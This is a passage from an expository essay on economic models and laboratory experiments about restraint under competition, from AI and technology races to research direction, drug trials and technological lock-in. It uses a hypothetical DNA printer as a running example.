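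None of these models includes outside investors, who are central to competitive investment pressure. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms pay nothing to develop the technology, so they never have to raise money, and a firm that pauses can resume at full speed at any time. A real company that pauses may lose the staff and funding it would need to start again. Its threat to race if its rival cheats would then be less believable, and conditional restraint relies on that threat.

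Investors could also encourage restraint. A fund that owned both firms in the worked example would avoid the trap between hazards of 2.5% and 4% a year, because it would gain nothing when one of its companies took business from the other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the reasons firms keep racing into impatience, the danger each firm imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. Common ownership would address the contest and the danger the two firms impose on each other. But below a hazard of 2.5% a year, a fund that cared only about returns would still want both companies to race, because it would earn more than if both paced.

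## Laboratory experiments on restraint under competition

A mathematical model shows what players would do if each chose the best response to everyone else's choices. Real people may be more trusting or careless than that, and some refuse to do harm however much they lose by refusing. Experimenters can test how people behave by giving them a simplified version of the choice and paying them according to the result.

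### A race for a small prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han ran an experiment that 340 people completed. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other participant, and earned £2 for taking part plus a bonus of up to £5.

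In each round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points in that round. If both players chose safe, each got 1 point, and if both chose unsafe, each got 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

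The winner then faced a possible setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. Its probability was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group of participants. The loser faced no such risk. The table gives the average points each player would earn if each kept to one choice throughout the race, and how often participants actually chose unsafe after the first round.

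| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

At the two higher risks, a pair gave up most of its expected earnings by racing, yet participants chose the unsafe option more than half the time. A player who stays safe against an opponent who never does will lose the race and collect only about 5 points, which is slightly worse than racing too, even at a maximum risk of 90%.

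Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They added the 10% group later. Its members chose unsafe more often, but 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The gap between the 10% group and the others is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality and other personal characteristics.

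The opponent's previous move mattered more. The odds that a participant would choose unsafe more than doubled after the opponent did so, which would raise a 50% chance to 70%. But some pairs may have been reckless from the start, so that both players often chose unsafe without provoking each other. The effect is weaker in a second analysis in the paper, which accounts for each pair's general tendency. For a participant who had just chosen safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of choosing unsafe by about a third in this analysis, compared with about 90% in the main one, and the smaller effect narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

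The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This effect was statistically significant in only one of the four versions of the main analysis that included position. After choosing unsafe themselves, players who were further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe again. None of these comparisons was planned in advance, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn that they do not establish cause and effect.

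Before the race, each participant also picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to choose the unsafe option in the race. This counts against the idea that races are dangerous mainly because they attract people who enjoy risk, although a single choice between small gambles is a crude measure of attitude to risk.

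To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population using four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move, one starting with safe and the other with unsafe. Successful strategies spread by imitation. At a maximum risk of 10%, always unsafe does best. At 60%, the copier that starts with unsafe dominates, and at 90% the copier that starts with safe does.

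Unconditional safety never wins because an opponent who makes one unsafe move and then copies safe play finishes half a step ahead and takes the prize at very little risk. At 90%, a player who opens safe and then copies its opponent benefits from losing to an unsafe one, because it stays half a step behind throughout, collects its earnings each round and never faces the setback.

These strategies explain how conditional behaviour could persist, but participants may not have used them. The simulation fits the data best when success hardly influences which strategies people adopt and random switching is common, so much of what participants did looks like noise.

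The experiment also had no condition without a rival, so the results cannot show how much less often people would have chosen the unsafe option if they had not been competing.

### Harm to others, and repeated temptation

Unsafe players in that race risked only their own winnings, whereas a company that sells a DNA printer to a careless customer endangers other people. *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013) tested how trade affects people's reluctance to harm a third party. The experimenters offered 124 students in Bonn €10 each to let them gas a healthy young mouse, and 46% accepted. Other students bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to divide €20, and the mouse was killed only if they agreed on a price. Of the 36 sellers in these pairs, 26 (72%) accepted €10 or less. In a market with several buyers and sellers, the price of a mouse's life fell steeply.

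Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. Within months, Breyer and Weimann (2013) argued in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* that the results supported the opposite conclusion. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, found a problem with the comparison. The students who decided alone made one decision, but the pairs bargained ten times, and Falk and Szech counted the lowest price each seller accepted in any of the ten rounds.

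Bartling and colleagues therefore varied the market and the number of decisions separately, with students in Zurich. The students chose between up to 20 extra Swiss francs and a donation of 60 francs that would pay for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. Some bargained in pairs over how to split the 20 francs. Others decided alone which splits between themselves and a passive partner they would accept. The table shows the share who accepted 10 francs or less at least once.

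| | One decision | Ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The original difference reappears between the top-left and bottom-right cells of the table, but repetition accounts for almost all of it. Bargaining made no significant difference in either column. The participants also understood the ethics. When Bartling and colleagues asked 62 other students how most people would judge taking the money, 61 said most would call it socially inappropriate.

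The share of people accepting 10 francs or less stayed about the same from round to round, so repetition did not make people steadily more selfish. About two fifths of those who decided alone ten times set the same minimum price every time, and they accepted 10 francs or less about as often as people who decided only once. The rest changed their minimum price between rounds. In the round where they set their highest minimum, they accepted 10 francs or less about as often as people who decided once, but in the round where they set their lowest, nearly 90% did. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may treat one good decision as permission for a worse one later.

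This matters for any restraint that has to last. Directors who shelve a DNA printer this year will face the same proposal next year, perhaps with a better offer from a customer. If they waver as these participants did, they will eventually build it, and one approval is enough when nobody can withdraw the product afterwards. A rule that is hard to reverse would protect them better than deciding again each year.

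### "If I don't, someone else will"

In the two-person bargain over a mouse, either student could save the animal by refusing. The futility argument is about cases where refusing saves nothing because somebody else will do the harm. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, created such a case by putting 128 students into groups of eight. Each student chose whether to take €10 without knowing what the others were doing. If anyone in the group took the money, eight mice died. A student's choice was therefore pivotal, or decisive, only if the other seven all refused.

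In these groups 58.6% took the money, compared with 46.0% of students who each decided alone about one mouse. The comparison group seems to be the same 124 students as in *Morals and Markets*, so the two mouse experiments are not fully independent. Every group contained at least one person who took the money, and all the mice died. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have died without the experiment, but the students learned this only afterwards.

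Falk and colleagues then ran a version with a charity that helps children with cancer. A student deciding alone could keep €10 or have €15 go to the charity, and 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where a single student keeping the money cancelled a €120 donation, 58.3% kept it. When the groups were unexpectedly asked to decide again, after learning that someone had cancelled the first donation, the share rose to 70.8%. Among students who decided again alone, it barely changed.

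A third version shows replacement reasoning more directly, because the eight members chose one after another and knew what the earlier ones had done. About a third took the money when the donation was still intact, compared with about 95% once an earlier member had cancelled it. Restraint therefore depended heavily on whether it could still save the donation.

Participants overestimated their influence, so they were not claiming to be powerless as an excuse. Given how often people chose selfishly in the simultaneous charity game, the chance that all seven others in a group would give was about 0.2%, and most students thought it considerably higher. In the sequential version, students who moved first and refused the money saved the donation in 2 of 17 cases, while first movers on average had put their chance at 31%. Falk and colleagues also asked 87 uninvolved people to estimate the chance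 of being pivotal in the simultaneous game, and they gave similar answers to the participants. Better information would therefore have produced less restraint in these games.

That result depends on how the groups worked. A single defection in a group of eight was enough to cause all the damage, which made leakage complete. If each selfish choice had killed only one mouse, refusing would have saved a mouse whatever the others did. Many industries fall between these two cases. The group game therefore tests how people act when the futility argument is nearly true, but gives little evidence of how often it is true.

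Among the students who were certain that their choice would change nothing for the mice, 17.9% still refused the money. The figure in the simultaneous charity game was 17.7%. Falk and colleagues take this as a sign that some people follow a moral rule whatever the consequences, although a few may have misunderstood. A minority of that size can staff a pressure group or start a cautious company, but it cannot prevent the harm in a contest where one defector is enough to cause it.

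Falk and colleagues connect their results to the former finance chief of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its losses. He said that if he had refused to go along, the company would have found another finance chief, but that this did not excuse him. His case suggests that people can reason this way about colleagues as well as rival companies. An engineer who objects to a product may expect a colleague to finish it, even if no rival firm could.

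### Buyers and sellers who pay to avoid harm

Customers who are willing to pay more for harmless products can at least partly compensate sellers for restraint. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) set up a laboratory market in which sellers could offer a product that was cheap to make but harmed a third party, or a harmless version that cost more to make, and buyers could choose between them. In Switzerland, many sellers offered the harmless version and many buyers paid extra for it, and this continued over time. The behaviour generally persisted when the experimenters increased competition among sellers or limited buyers' information.

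Two results were less encouraging. Participants acting as buyers showed less concern for the third party than people making a comparable choice outside a market, so the experiment with leprosy donations does not show that markets in general preserve such concern. Bartling, Weber and Yao also found that harmful production was significantly more common in the market they ran in China than in the Swiss one, even though Chinese and Swiss participants showed similar concern outside the market. A company relying on its customers' conscience would therefore need to know who its customers are.

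*Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, records one successful replication, from 2019. That experiment also found that it made only a slight difference whether the harm fell on a few people or was spread thinly over many. This is relevant to technologies whose damage nobody feels strongly. In a 2024 study reported by the German science news service idw, Bartling, Valero, Weber and Yao concluded that public discussion among market participants could promote responsible behaviour. They did not examine differences in nationality or income, which might make agreement harder.

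Customers' consciences would probably do less to restrain a DNA company. Customers see the price and delivery date but would have trouble telling whether the company screens its orders properly. The buyer may also be dangerous, since someone who wants to assemble a virus will pay extra for a printer without screening. Other customers' consciences therefore protect the public only if every supplier depends on those customers.

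### Avoiding a disaster together

In a collective-risk game, all players risk losing the money they kept if the group contributes too little. Milinski and colleagues (2008) introduced it in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Students played in groups of six, starting with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, each student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group's payments reached €120, everybody kept whatever they had left. If not, there was a 90%, 50% or 10% chance, depending on the group, that everybody lost it.

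A student who paid an equal share of the target gave up €20 and kept €20. At a 90% risk of loss, members of a group that paid nothing could expect to keep only €4 each, yet only five of the ten groups reached the target. At 50%, paying nothing was worth the same €20 on average as paying an equal share, and one group in ten succeeded. At 10%, paying nothing was worth €36, and no group succeeded. The failures at low risk are to be expected from people looking after their money. Those at 90% are more worrying, because everyone in those groups would have been better off succeeding, and they knew the target from the start.

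*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) examined how players behave when they do not know how much restraint is enough. The experiment put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips, the first ten costing €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15. Before choosing, the students could make non-binding proposals for a group target and non-binding pledges of what they would give.

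When the students knew the threshold was 150 chips, most groups avoided the loss. They also did well when they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. When the threshold itself could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, cooperation collapsed.

The payments explain the difference. With a known threshold of 150, if everyone gives 15 chips, withholding one expensive chip saves a player €1 but loses them €15, so nobody gains by cheating as long as the others keep their word. With the uncertain threshold, once a group has given 100 chips, each additional chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. An expensive chip costs its contributor €1 and brings them about €0.20, made up of €0.15 from the lower risk and the €0.05 return. It is worth €2 to the ten members together, so the group should keep contributing, but each member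 does better by leaving it to others. Once contributions are below 100, even a cheap chip costs its owner more than it returns, and adding one does not reduce the danger.

With these payments, players should regain the incentive to cooperate once the range of uncertainty spans fewer than about 16 chips, because each chip then changes the chance of disaster by more than six percentage points. Barrett and Dannenberg found such a dividing line in a follow-up experiment in 2014. Groups with a narrow enough range often avoided the disaster, while groups with a wide range almost always failed to.

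Developers of a new technology usually resemble the groups that failed. Suppose experts can say only that a DNA printer becomes dangerous when it can make strands longer than some limit between 2,000 and 10,000 letters. A company with a 4,000-letter machine can argue that 100 more letters add almost nothing to the risk. Every competitor can argue the same, and each may be right about its own step. If the companies knew that the limit was 5,000 letters, each would know which machine it must not sell and that selling it would bring on the danger.

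Research on where the danger begins can warn companies and also make an agreement easier to keep, because it gives them a precise limit. In these games, better estimates of how bad the disaster would be increased cooperation much less. An industry could also set its limit well below the real danger and treat any breach as serious. But a company that crossed that limit would face only the penalty the others were willing to impose, whereas in the game with a known threshold, the loss followed automatically when a group fell short.

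Competing developers may face both a race to win and the risk of a shared disaster, but each experiment included only one of these. The online race had a winner, while students in the collective-risk games faced a shared disaster. Developers would therefore probably succeed less often than the student groups that knew the threshold.

### Small stakes and missing investors

The sums in all these experiments were small, and it is hard to say which way this biases the results. Someone who refuses €10 to keep a good opinion of themselves may find €10 million harder to refuse, but people may also gamble with a £2 prize in a way they would never gamble with their livelihood or other people's lives. A race that ends within 20 minutes also leaves no time to build a reputation, negotiate an agreement or change the law.

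Nearly all the participants outside the online race were university students, and the experimenters assigned them their roles. People who run technology companies chose their roles, often because they believed in the product. Those with the strongest doubts may have already left, so a company might have fewer unconditional refusers than a student sample.

Participants in the online race could also see their opponent's last move, total earnings, accumulated risk and position, which is much more than a company knows about its rival. If people respond to what they believe the other side is doing, a false report that a rival has dropped its precautions could have the same effect as a true one, but the experiment did not test this.

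The largest omission is outside capital. The experimenters supplied the money, and a player who chose safe in every round could continue on the same terms as one who never did. The game had no investors who could move funds to the opponent and no employees who could leave to join them. It therefore measured how people respond to a rival and a prize, but not how they respond to the threat of losing the means to compete if they fall behind. That threat could make people in a company give up restraint sooner than the participants did, although investors who stood to gain from restraint could have the opposite effect.

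Companies also divide decisions among people with different information and interests. Engineers may know about a danger that the board never hears of, and be unaware of a loan that the board knows about. A participant could choose the safe option without anyone's approval, but a director who wants to hold back has to persuade colleagues and perhaps shareholders, some of whom may already think that refusing would change nothing.

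## How rewards steer research: models checked against data

Participants in the laboratory races could speed up or hold back, but they could not switch to a different race. Companies and scientists can choose which problems to work on, and their separate choices determine which technologies arrive first and in which version. Economists call this the direction of research. It matters for restraint because a developer who gives up one project usually starts another.

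### Ten teams and three problems

Suppose ten equally good teams choose among three problems worth 100, 40 and 12, both to the solver and to society. One team is enough to solve a problem. Teams on the same problem are equally likely to finish first, so each can expect an equal share of its value on average.

Seven teams choose the first problem and expect 14.3 each. Three choose the second and expect 13.3 each. Nobody chooses the third, which would yield 12. No team can gain by moving, since an eighth team on the first problem would expect 12.5 and a fourth on the second would expect 10. Society gets 140 out of a possible 152.

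If one of the seven teams quits, a team working on the second problem will replace it, because switching raises that team's expected income from 13.3 to 14.3.

| | Teams on each problem | Quitter's income from research | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 7, 3, 0 | 14.3 | 140 |
| The team stops research | 7, 2, 0 | 0 | 140 |
| The team takes the third problem | 7, 2, 1 | 12 | 152 |

If the team abstains, another team does the same work and nothing else changes. If it takes the third problem instead, another team still replaces it on the first, but society gains 12 from a result it would otherwise have missed. The team gives up 2.3 by switching. For the same reason, a DNA company that cannot stop the printer may still do some good by turning to screening software.

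The example assumes that teams know what each problem is worth, see where the others are working and can move freely. *Coordination Frictions and Economic Growth* (Gabrovski, 2018) instead models firms that choose without coordinating, as real firms often do. The example also assumes that a single team is certain to succeed. If each team instead has an independent 50% chance, eight teams choose the first problem and two the second. When one of the eight quits, nobody replaces it, because the two teams on the second problem are better off where they are. The chance that somebody solves the first problem falls only from 99.6% to 99.2%. So if a field is already crowded, one developer's absence can make almost no difference, even when no rival steps in.

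The team also gives up more by redirecting its work in this version. It would expect 6 from the third problem, about half of the 12.5 it expected before. Society gains 5.6 on balance because much of the team's old income came at the expense of the other seven, but that gain is smaller than the team's loss.

### Why competition crowds the best problems

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, analyse the same mechanism with a fixed supply of researchers and a range of problems. If m researchers work on a problem worth z, and P(m) is their chance of solving it, each expects to earn zP(m)/m. Society gains zP′(m) from one more researcher, which is the increase in the chance of success multiplied by the problem's value. Each researcher's expected income is larger than this gain because each additional researcher raises the chance of success by less than the one before.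 The difference is income that the newcomer takes from the other researchers.

This happens on every problem, so it misdirects research only if it is worse on some than on others. Hopenhayn and Squintani use the standard model of a patent race, where each researcher has a constant chance of success at any moment, and show that it is worse on the most valuable problems. Above a minimum value, competition makes the number of researchers on a problem rise in proportion to the problem's value, while a planner maximizing total value would let it rise only with the square root of that value.

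Competition also leads researchers to solve good problems too early. In one example in the paper, two researchers face problems worth 3 and 1. A researcher working alone solves a problem with probability 3/8, and two working together solve it with probability 1/2. If they have one period, putting both on the larger problem and splitting them have the same expected value to society, 1.5. If they have two periods, splitting is slightly better, at 2.55 against 2.50, because the larger problem is more likely to remain open for the second period, when both can work on it. But a researcher who switched to the smaller problem would lower their own expected earnings from 1.25 to 0.90, so both stay on the larger one.

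All of this can happen even if the technology isn't dangerous. Hopenhayn and Squintani assume that every invention is worth as much to society as to its inventor, and they still find that rivals rush into the most rewarding fields. Society may therefore lose very little when a company leaves such a field.

How much value competition wastes is uncertain. Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that when researchers stay with one problem, the best allocation is worth at most about 20% more than the competitive one, given a common assumption about how values vary. When researchers move on after each solution and new problems keep arriving, competition achieves only 28% of the best possible value if redeploying researchers costs $1 million, and about 17% as that cost approaches zero. But in their model with a fixed set of problems, competition is fully efficient if redeployment costs nothing. The waste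 could therefore be very large, but these estimates don't measure it in any actual industry.

Patents don't solve this crowding, because they give inventors rights over solutions, not over problems that are still open. The owner of a problem would hire only as many researchers as were worth paying for. An owner could also keep everyone off a dangerous problem, which nobody can do when the problem has no owner. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidising less profitable lines of research instead.

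Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, describe a different error, in which firms race towards easy but less valuable projects. Firms in their model also pursue difficult inventions when they can keep a larger share of the social value. The two papers disagree less than they seem to about whether firms crowd into the best problems or the easiest, because Hopenhayn and Squintani define an attractive problem by its expected return. An easy problem with a modest prize can therefore attract a crowd in their model too.

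Larger prizes may not help. Bryan and Lemus conclude that a policy can correct the direction of research only if it takes account of inventions that firms could have made but didn't. A version of their abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution (2017) adds that patents and prizes may leave society worse off than no policy. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) examines drug research during the Covid-19 pandemic. As rewards rose, more firms entered, and the added competition moved effort towards less promising projects that firms could finish sooner. Bryan and colleagues estimate that a planner would have had 74% more firms working on vaccines and 17% more on new compounds. Both figures depend on their model of what a planner would choose, which nobody can observe directly.

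### Races to publish protein structures

Scientists compete for priority, the credit for publishing a discovery first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies how this competition affects the quality of their work in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A team grows a crystal of the protein, exposes it to X-rays and fits a model to the resulting data. It then deposits the structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which checks the quality of every structure in the same way, so the team cannot hide the effects of rushing.

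The sample contained 20,434 proteins whose structures were deposited for the first time. Hill and Stein predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only facts available beforehand, such as the organism the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about the protein. They called this prediction the protein's potential, and compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

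Among ordinary university and company laboratories, two teams raced to determine the structures of about 6% of low-potential proteins. The share was nearly 4 percentage points higher for high-potential proteins. Teams also finished high-potential structures faster, but those structures were worse on a quality score combining three technical measures.

| Comparison | Time from X-ray data to deposit | Quality, in standard deviations |
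|---|---|---|
| High against low potential, ordinary laboratories | 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 lower |
| The same, after subtracting the difference among publicly funded groups | More than 4 months shorter | 0.4 lower |
| Human proteins against others | About 2 months shorter | 0.2 lower |

Important proteins may also be harder to solve, but adjusting for protein size reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. For a stronger test, Hill and Stein compared other laboratories with structural-genomics groups, which are publicly funded to map many kinds of protein. These groups publish papers on only about 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they have less reason to fear losing a race. They spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins, and the quality of their structures fell much less as potential rose. The 0.4 in the table is the estimated part of the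 decline due to competition, based on this comparison. The estimate is fair only if unmeasured difficulty rises equally with potential in both groups, but the structural-genomics groups worked on simpler and less studied proteins.

The last row relies on human proteins attracting more races because of their medical uses. Hill and Stein assume that this extra competition is the only reason the structures of human proteins differ in quality from others. They found that human proteins were, if anything, slightly simpler than others, so difficulty doesn't explain the result. But a laboratory might release a medically useful structure early because doctors need it, even without competitors.

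Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists answered questions about an imaginary project. They planned to finish in 11 months if they had read that a rival was very likely, and in 17 months if they had read that a rival was unlikely. Those who expected a rival also planned slightly fewer quality checks. A survey of 8,237 researchers found a similar effect on speed across the other fields it covered, and a similar effect on quality in most of them. The answers are stated intentions, and fewer than one in ten of the people contacted replied, but the results agree with the archive data.

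The penalty for losing a scientific race is smaller than one might expect. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that losing teams received 21% fewer citations, and an earlier draft (2023) found that they were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all. Scientists therefore seem to cut months from a project to avoid a partial loss, so competition can affect conduct even when the winner doesn't take everything.

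Other teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. They usually had to start with a new crystal, so this cost more than if the first team had slowed down. *Race to the Bottom* estimates that these improvements have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at about $120,000 per structure.

The study therefore supports part of the futility argument, since competition does change how quickly people work and what they produce. But publicly funded groups using the same techniques in the same field behaved differently, apparently because their funders rewarded them for something else. This suggests that funders can get more careful work by changing the rewards, without asking anyone to sacrifice a career. The data end in 2018, and the races may have changed since. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of structures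 that the AI system AlphaFold2 had predicted without experiments (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*).

### Cancer drugs and short horizons

A company may avoid slow projects even if it has no rival. Budish, Roin and Williams, in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, examine this in cancer research. To show that a drug extends life, a company generally has to follow patients until enough of them have died. This takes longer for people with early-stage cancer, and longer still for people who don't yet have cancer. Companies usually file their patents before these trials, so part of the patent term passes during the trial.

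Suppose a patent lasts 20 years, and one drug's trial takes 3 years and another's takes 12. The first drug then has 17 years of protected sales and the second has 8. If the company discounts future profits at 10% a year and both drugs would earn the same each year, the slower drug is worth about 28% as much to the company as the faster one. Society also waits longer for the slower drug but keeps the benefits after the patent expires, so at the same discount rate the drug is worth about 42% as much to society as the faster one. If the slower drug were three times as useful and three times as profitable each year, society would prefer it, but the company would still choose the faster one.

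Budish and colleagues built a new dataset of cancer trials to test for this bias. They report that companies invest less in drugs for patient groups with higher survival rates, whose trials take longer. Low investment alone would not prove a distortion, since the science might be harder or the need less urgent, so they also compared private trials with public ones and looked at cases where companies could use surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for survival. They conclude from the combined evidence that private research is distorted away from long-term projects and that the number of years of life at stake appears large.

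Budish and colleagues name two possible causes, corporate short-termism and the fixed patent term. Neither depends on what a competitor does. If every company agreed to do more research on early-stage cancer, each would still lose years of protected sales by keeping the agreement. Similarly, if a DNA company spent five extra years testing its printer for misuse, an agreement with rivals would protect its market share during those years but wouldn't extend its patent. They consider remedies that address the causes directly, including changes to patent design, subsidies for slow research and wider use of surrogate endpoints.

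### Fuel prices and clean cars

Prices can also redirect research from one version of a technology to another. Economists call such shifts directed technical change, and policy and past research also influence them. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied car industry patents across 80 countries. They classed patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents on internal combustion engines as dirty.

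Fuel prices and taxes differ between countries and change over time, and each company depends on a different mix of national markets. Aghion and colleagues estimated each company's mix from where it had patented in earlier years. They could then test whether companies facing larger fuel price rises changed their research more. A 10% higher fuel price was associated with roughly 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones.

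Companies with many past patents in either clean or dirty technology also tended to produce more of the same kind. The kind of research that others did near their inventors influenced them too. Engineers build on what they and their neighbours already know, so a company that shifts to electric cars today is more likely to work on them ten years later.

This evidence concerns how companies respond to prices that governments and oil markets impose on a whole industry, rather than restraint that a company chooses. Patents also measure invention, and many inventions never reach a car. But the findings suggest that a temporary change in direction can outlast its cause, which doesn't happen in the ten-team example. In that example, a problem becomes more rewarding for the next team each time a team leaves it, whereas when knowledge accumulates, departures leave the next team less to build on.

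### How a technology becomes locked in

The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out the extreme case in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Increasing returns means that a technology becomes more useful to new adopters as more people adopt it, because users share know-how, suppliers make spare parts, and manufacturers learn to build it better. In Arthur's model, two technologies compete for two kinds of buyer, and each kind prefers a different technology. The buyers arrive in random order and choose once.

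Suppose the two technologies are DNA printers, an open one that prints anything and a screened one that checks every order. Half the laboratories prefer each type, and getting the type it prefers is worth an extra 9.5 units to a laboratory. Every earlier sale of a type makes it worth 1 unit more to the next buyer. While sales are close, each laboratory buys the type it prefers, so the lead moves up and down at random. Once one type leads by ten sales, even laboratories that prefer the other type buy it. Its lead then grows with every sale, and the market is locked in. With these numbers, lock-in happens after 100 sales on average.

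The chance that open printers win depends on their lead. It is 50% at the start, 60% with a lead of two, and 100% with a lead of ten. Suppose a supplier refuses to sell open printers to the first two buyers, who both want them. If the buyers leave with nothing, the chance stays at 50% instead of rising to 60%. If the supplier persuades them to take screened printers, it falls to 40%. Compared with selling them open printers, redirecting the buyers therefore lowers the chance by 20 percentage points, twice as much as turning them away. Both effects disappear if another supplier sells them open printers.

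After lock-in, refusing two sales makes no difference. If open printers lead by 500, somebody would have to offer more than 490 units to persuade even a laboratory that prefers screening to buy a screened printer. Without increasing returns, each laboratory would buy the printer it preferred, and an early refusal would have no lasting effect.

Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) applies this theory to the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to cool its core and slow the neutrons. Most of the world's nuclear power stations use this design. Cowan traces its dominance largely to the United States Navy, which wanted a compact reactor for submarines and chose light water early in reactor development. The Navy also tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in its second nuclear submarine, *Seawolf*, but later replaced it with a water-cooled one.

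When the American government wanted a civilian power station quickly, engineers already had experience with light-water reactors. The first large American station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began operating in 1957 with a reactor derived from the naval programme. In the 1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water stations at fixed prices and lost money on them, but the orders gave the companies more experience and persuaded other buyers that the design was ready. By the time rival designs could compete, light water was well established. France abandoned its own gas-graphite reactors for light water at the end of the decade.

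Cowan argues that light water was probably not the best design for power stations. This is hard to prove, because the alternatives never received the same investment. With as much development, gas-cooled reactors might have become cheaper and safer, or they might have shown faults that appear only after long use. Lock-in was also incomplete, since Canada continued to build reactors that use heavy water, a rarer form of water that absorbs fewer neutrons.

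### How rare is harmful lock-in?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that the evidence doesn't support the best-known examples of harmful lock-in. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they examined the claim that typists are stuck with the QWERTY keyboard although the rival Dvorak layout is much faster. They found that the tests favouring Dvorak's layout were badly designed and that August Dvorak, who had a financial interest in it, was involved in some of them. A more careful government study in the 1950s found no advantage that would justify retraining typists.

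In *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis argue that a critic of lock-in has to show that people could have known about a better option at the time and that switching would have been worth the cost. Showing that an early choice lasted isn't enough, because the choice may have been a good one. Later regret isn't enough either, because people may have chosen sensibly with what they knew. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that proven cases of lock-in are rare, because anyone who sees a much better technology can profit by promoting it. For example, an inventor can lend machines to early users, sell at a loss or offer to pay for retraining.

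The light-water reactor doesn't clearly meet their standard. Buyers in the 1960s had good reason to prefer a design with a record of use, and nobody has shown that they should have known another design was better. The history is stronger evidence that an early choice can shape an industry for decades than that this choice was a mistake.

Liebowitz and Margolis give good reason to doubt stories about inferior products persisting, but their objection is weaker when the better technology mainly benefits bystanders. An entrepreneur can profit from a faster keyboard because typists will pay for speed. A laboratory gains little from a printer that protects strangers from an engineered virus, so a supplier may never recover the cost of persuading it to switch. The market may therefore fail to correct an early choice of a dangerous printer, even if everyone knows which printer is safer.

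### When early restraint could last

Whether restraint lasts depends partly on how a departure affects those who remain. In a crowded field, a departure raises the expected reward for everyone else and may attract a replacement. Where users and knowledge build up around one version of a technology, a departure makes that version less useful to the next adopter. Many technologies show both effects at different stages. If several companies are racing to make the first DNA printer, one company's withdrawal would hardly delay it. But the first few dozen sales could still decide whether laboratories build their routines around open or screened machines.

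Early restraint is therefore more likely to last when it concerns which version of a technology is developed than when it concerns whether the technology exists at all. It also needs an alternative that can gain users in the meantime. A company that withholds open printers for a year only delays sales if no other kind is available, but if it has a screened printer ready, that year could give the screened version a lead. The same distinction applies to investors, who can withdraw money from one version or put it into another.

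The opportunity may be short and hard to recognise. In the printer example, restraint has lost half of its possible influence on the odds once open printers lead by five sales, a lead that a supplier would not find unusual. Collingridge's dilemma also applies here. His remedy of keeping several options open could be expensive, because a company that kept both versions on sale might have to sell the less popular one at a loss.

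Buyers may be better placed than developers to influence the result. The Navy was a customer choosing an engine for submarines, not a design for the world's power stations. A large first buyer can commit its orders to one version of a technology before a market exists, and a rival supplier cannot undo that choice simply by building the other version. A health ministry that bought only screened printers would have this advantage over a company that declined to make open ones.

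## Voluntary industry programmes and investors who abstain

A company that leaves a crowded field on its own may change very little, so companies often promise restraint jointly through a trade association. Banks and funds make similar promises about whom they will finance. Researchers can compare those who promised with those who did not to check whether anyone held back and whether others took their place.

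### The chemical industry's promise

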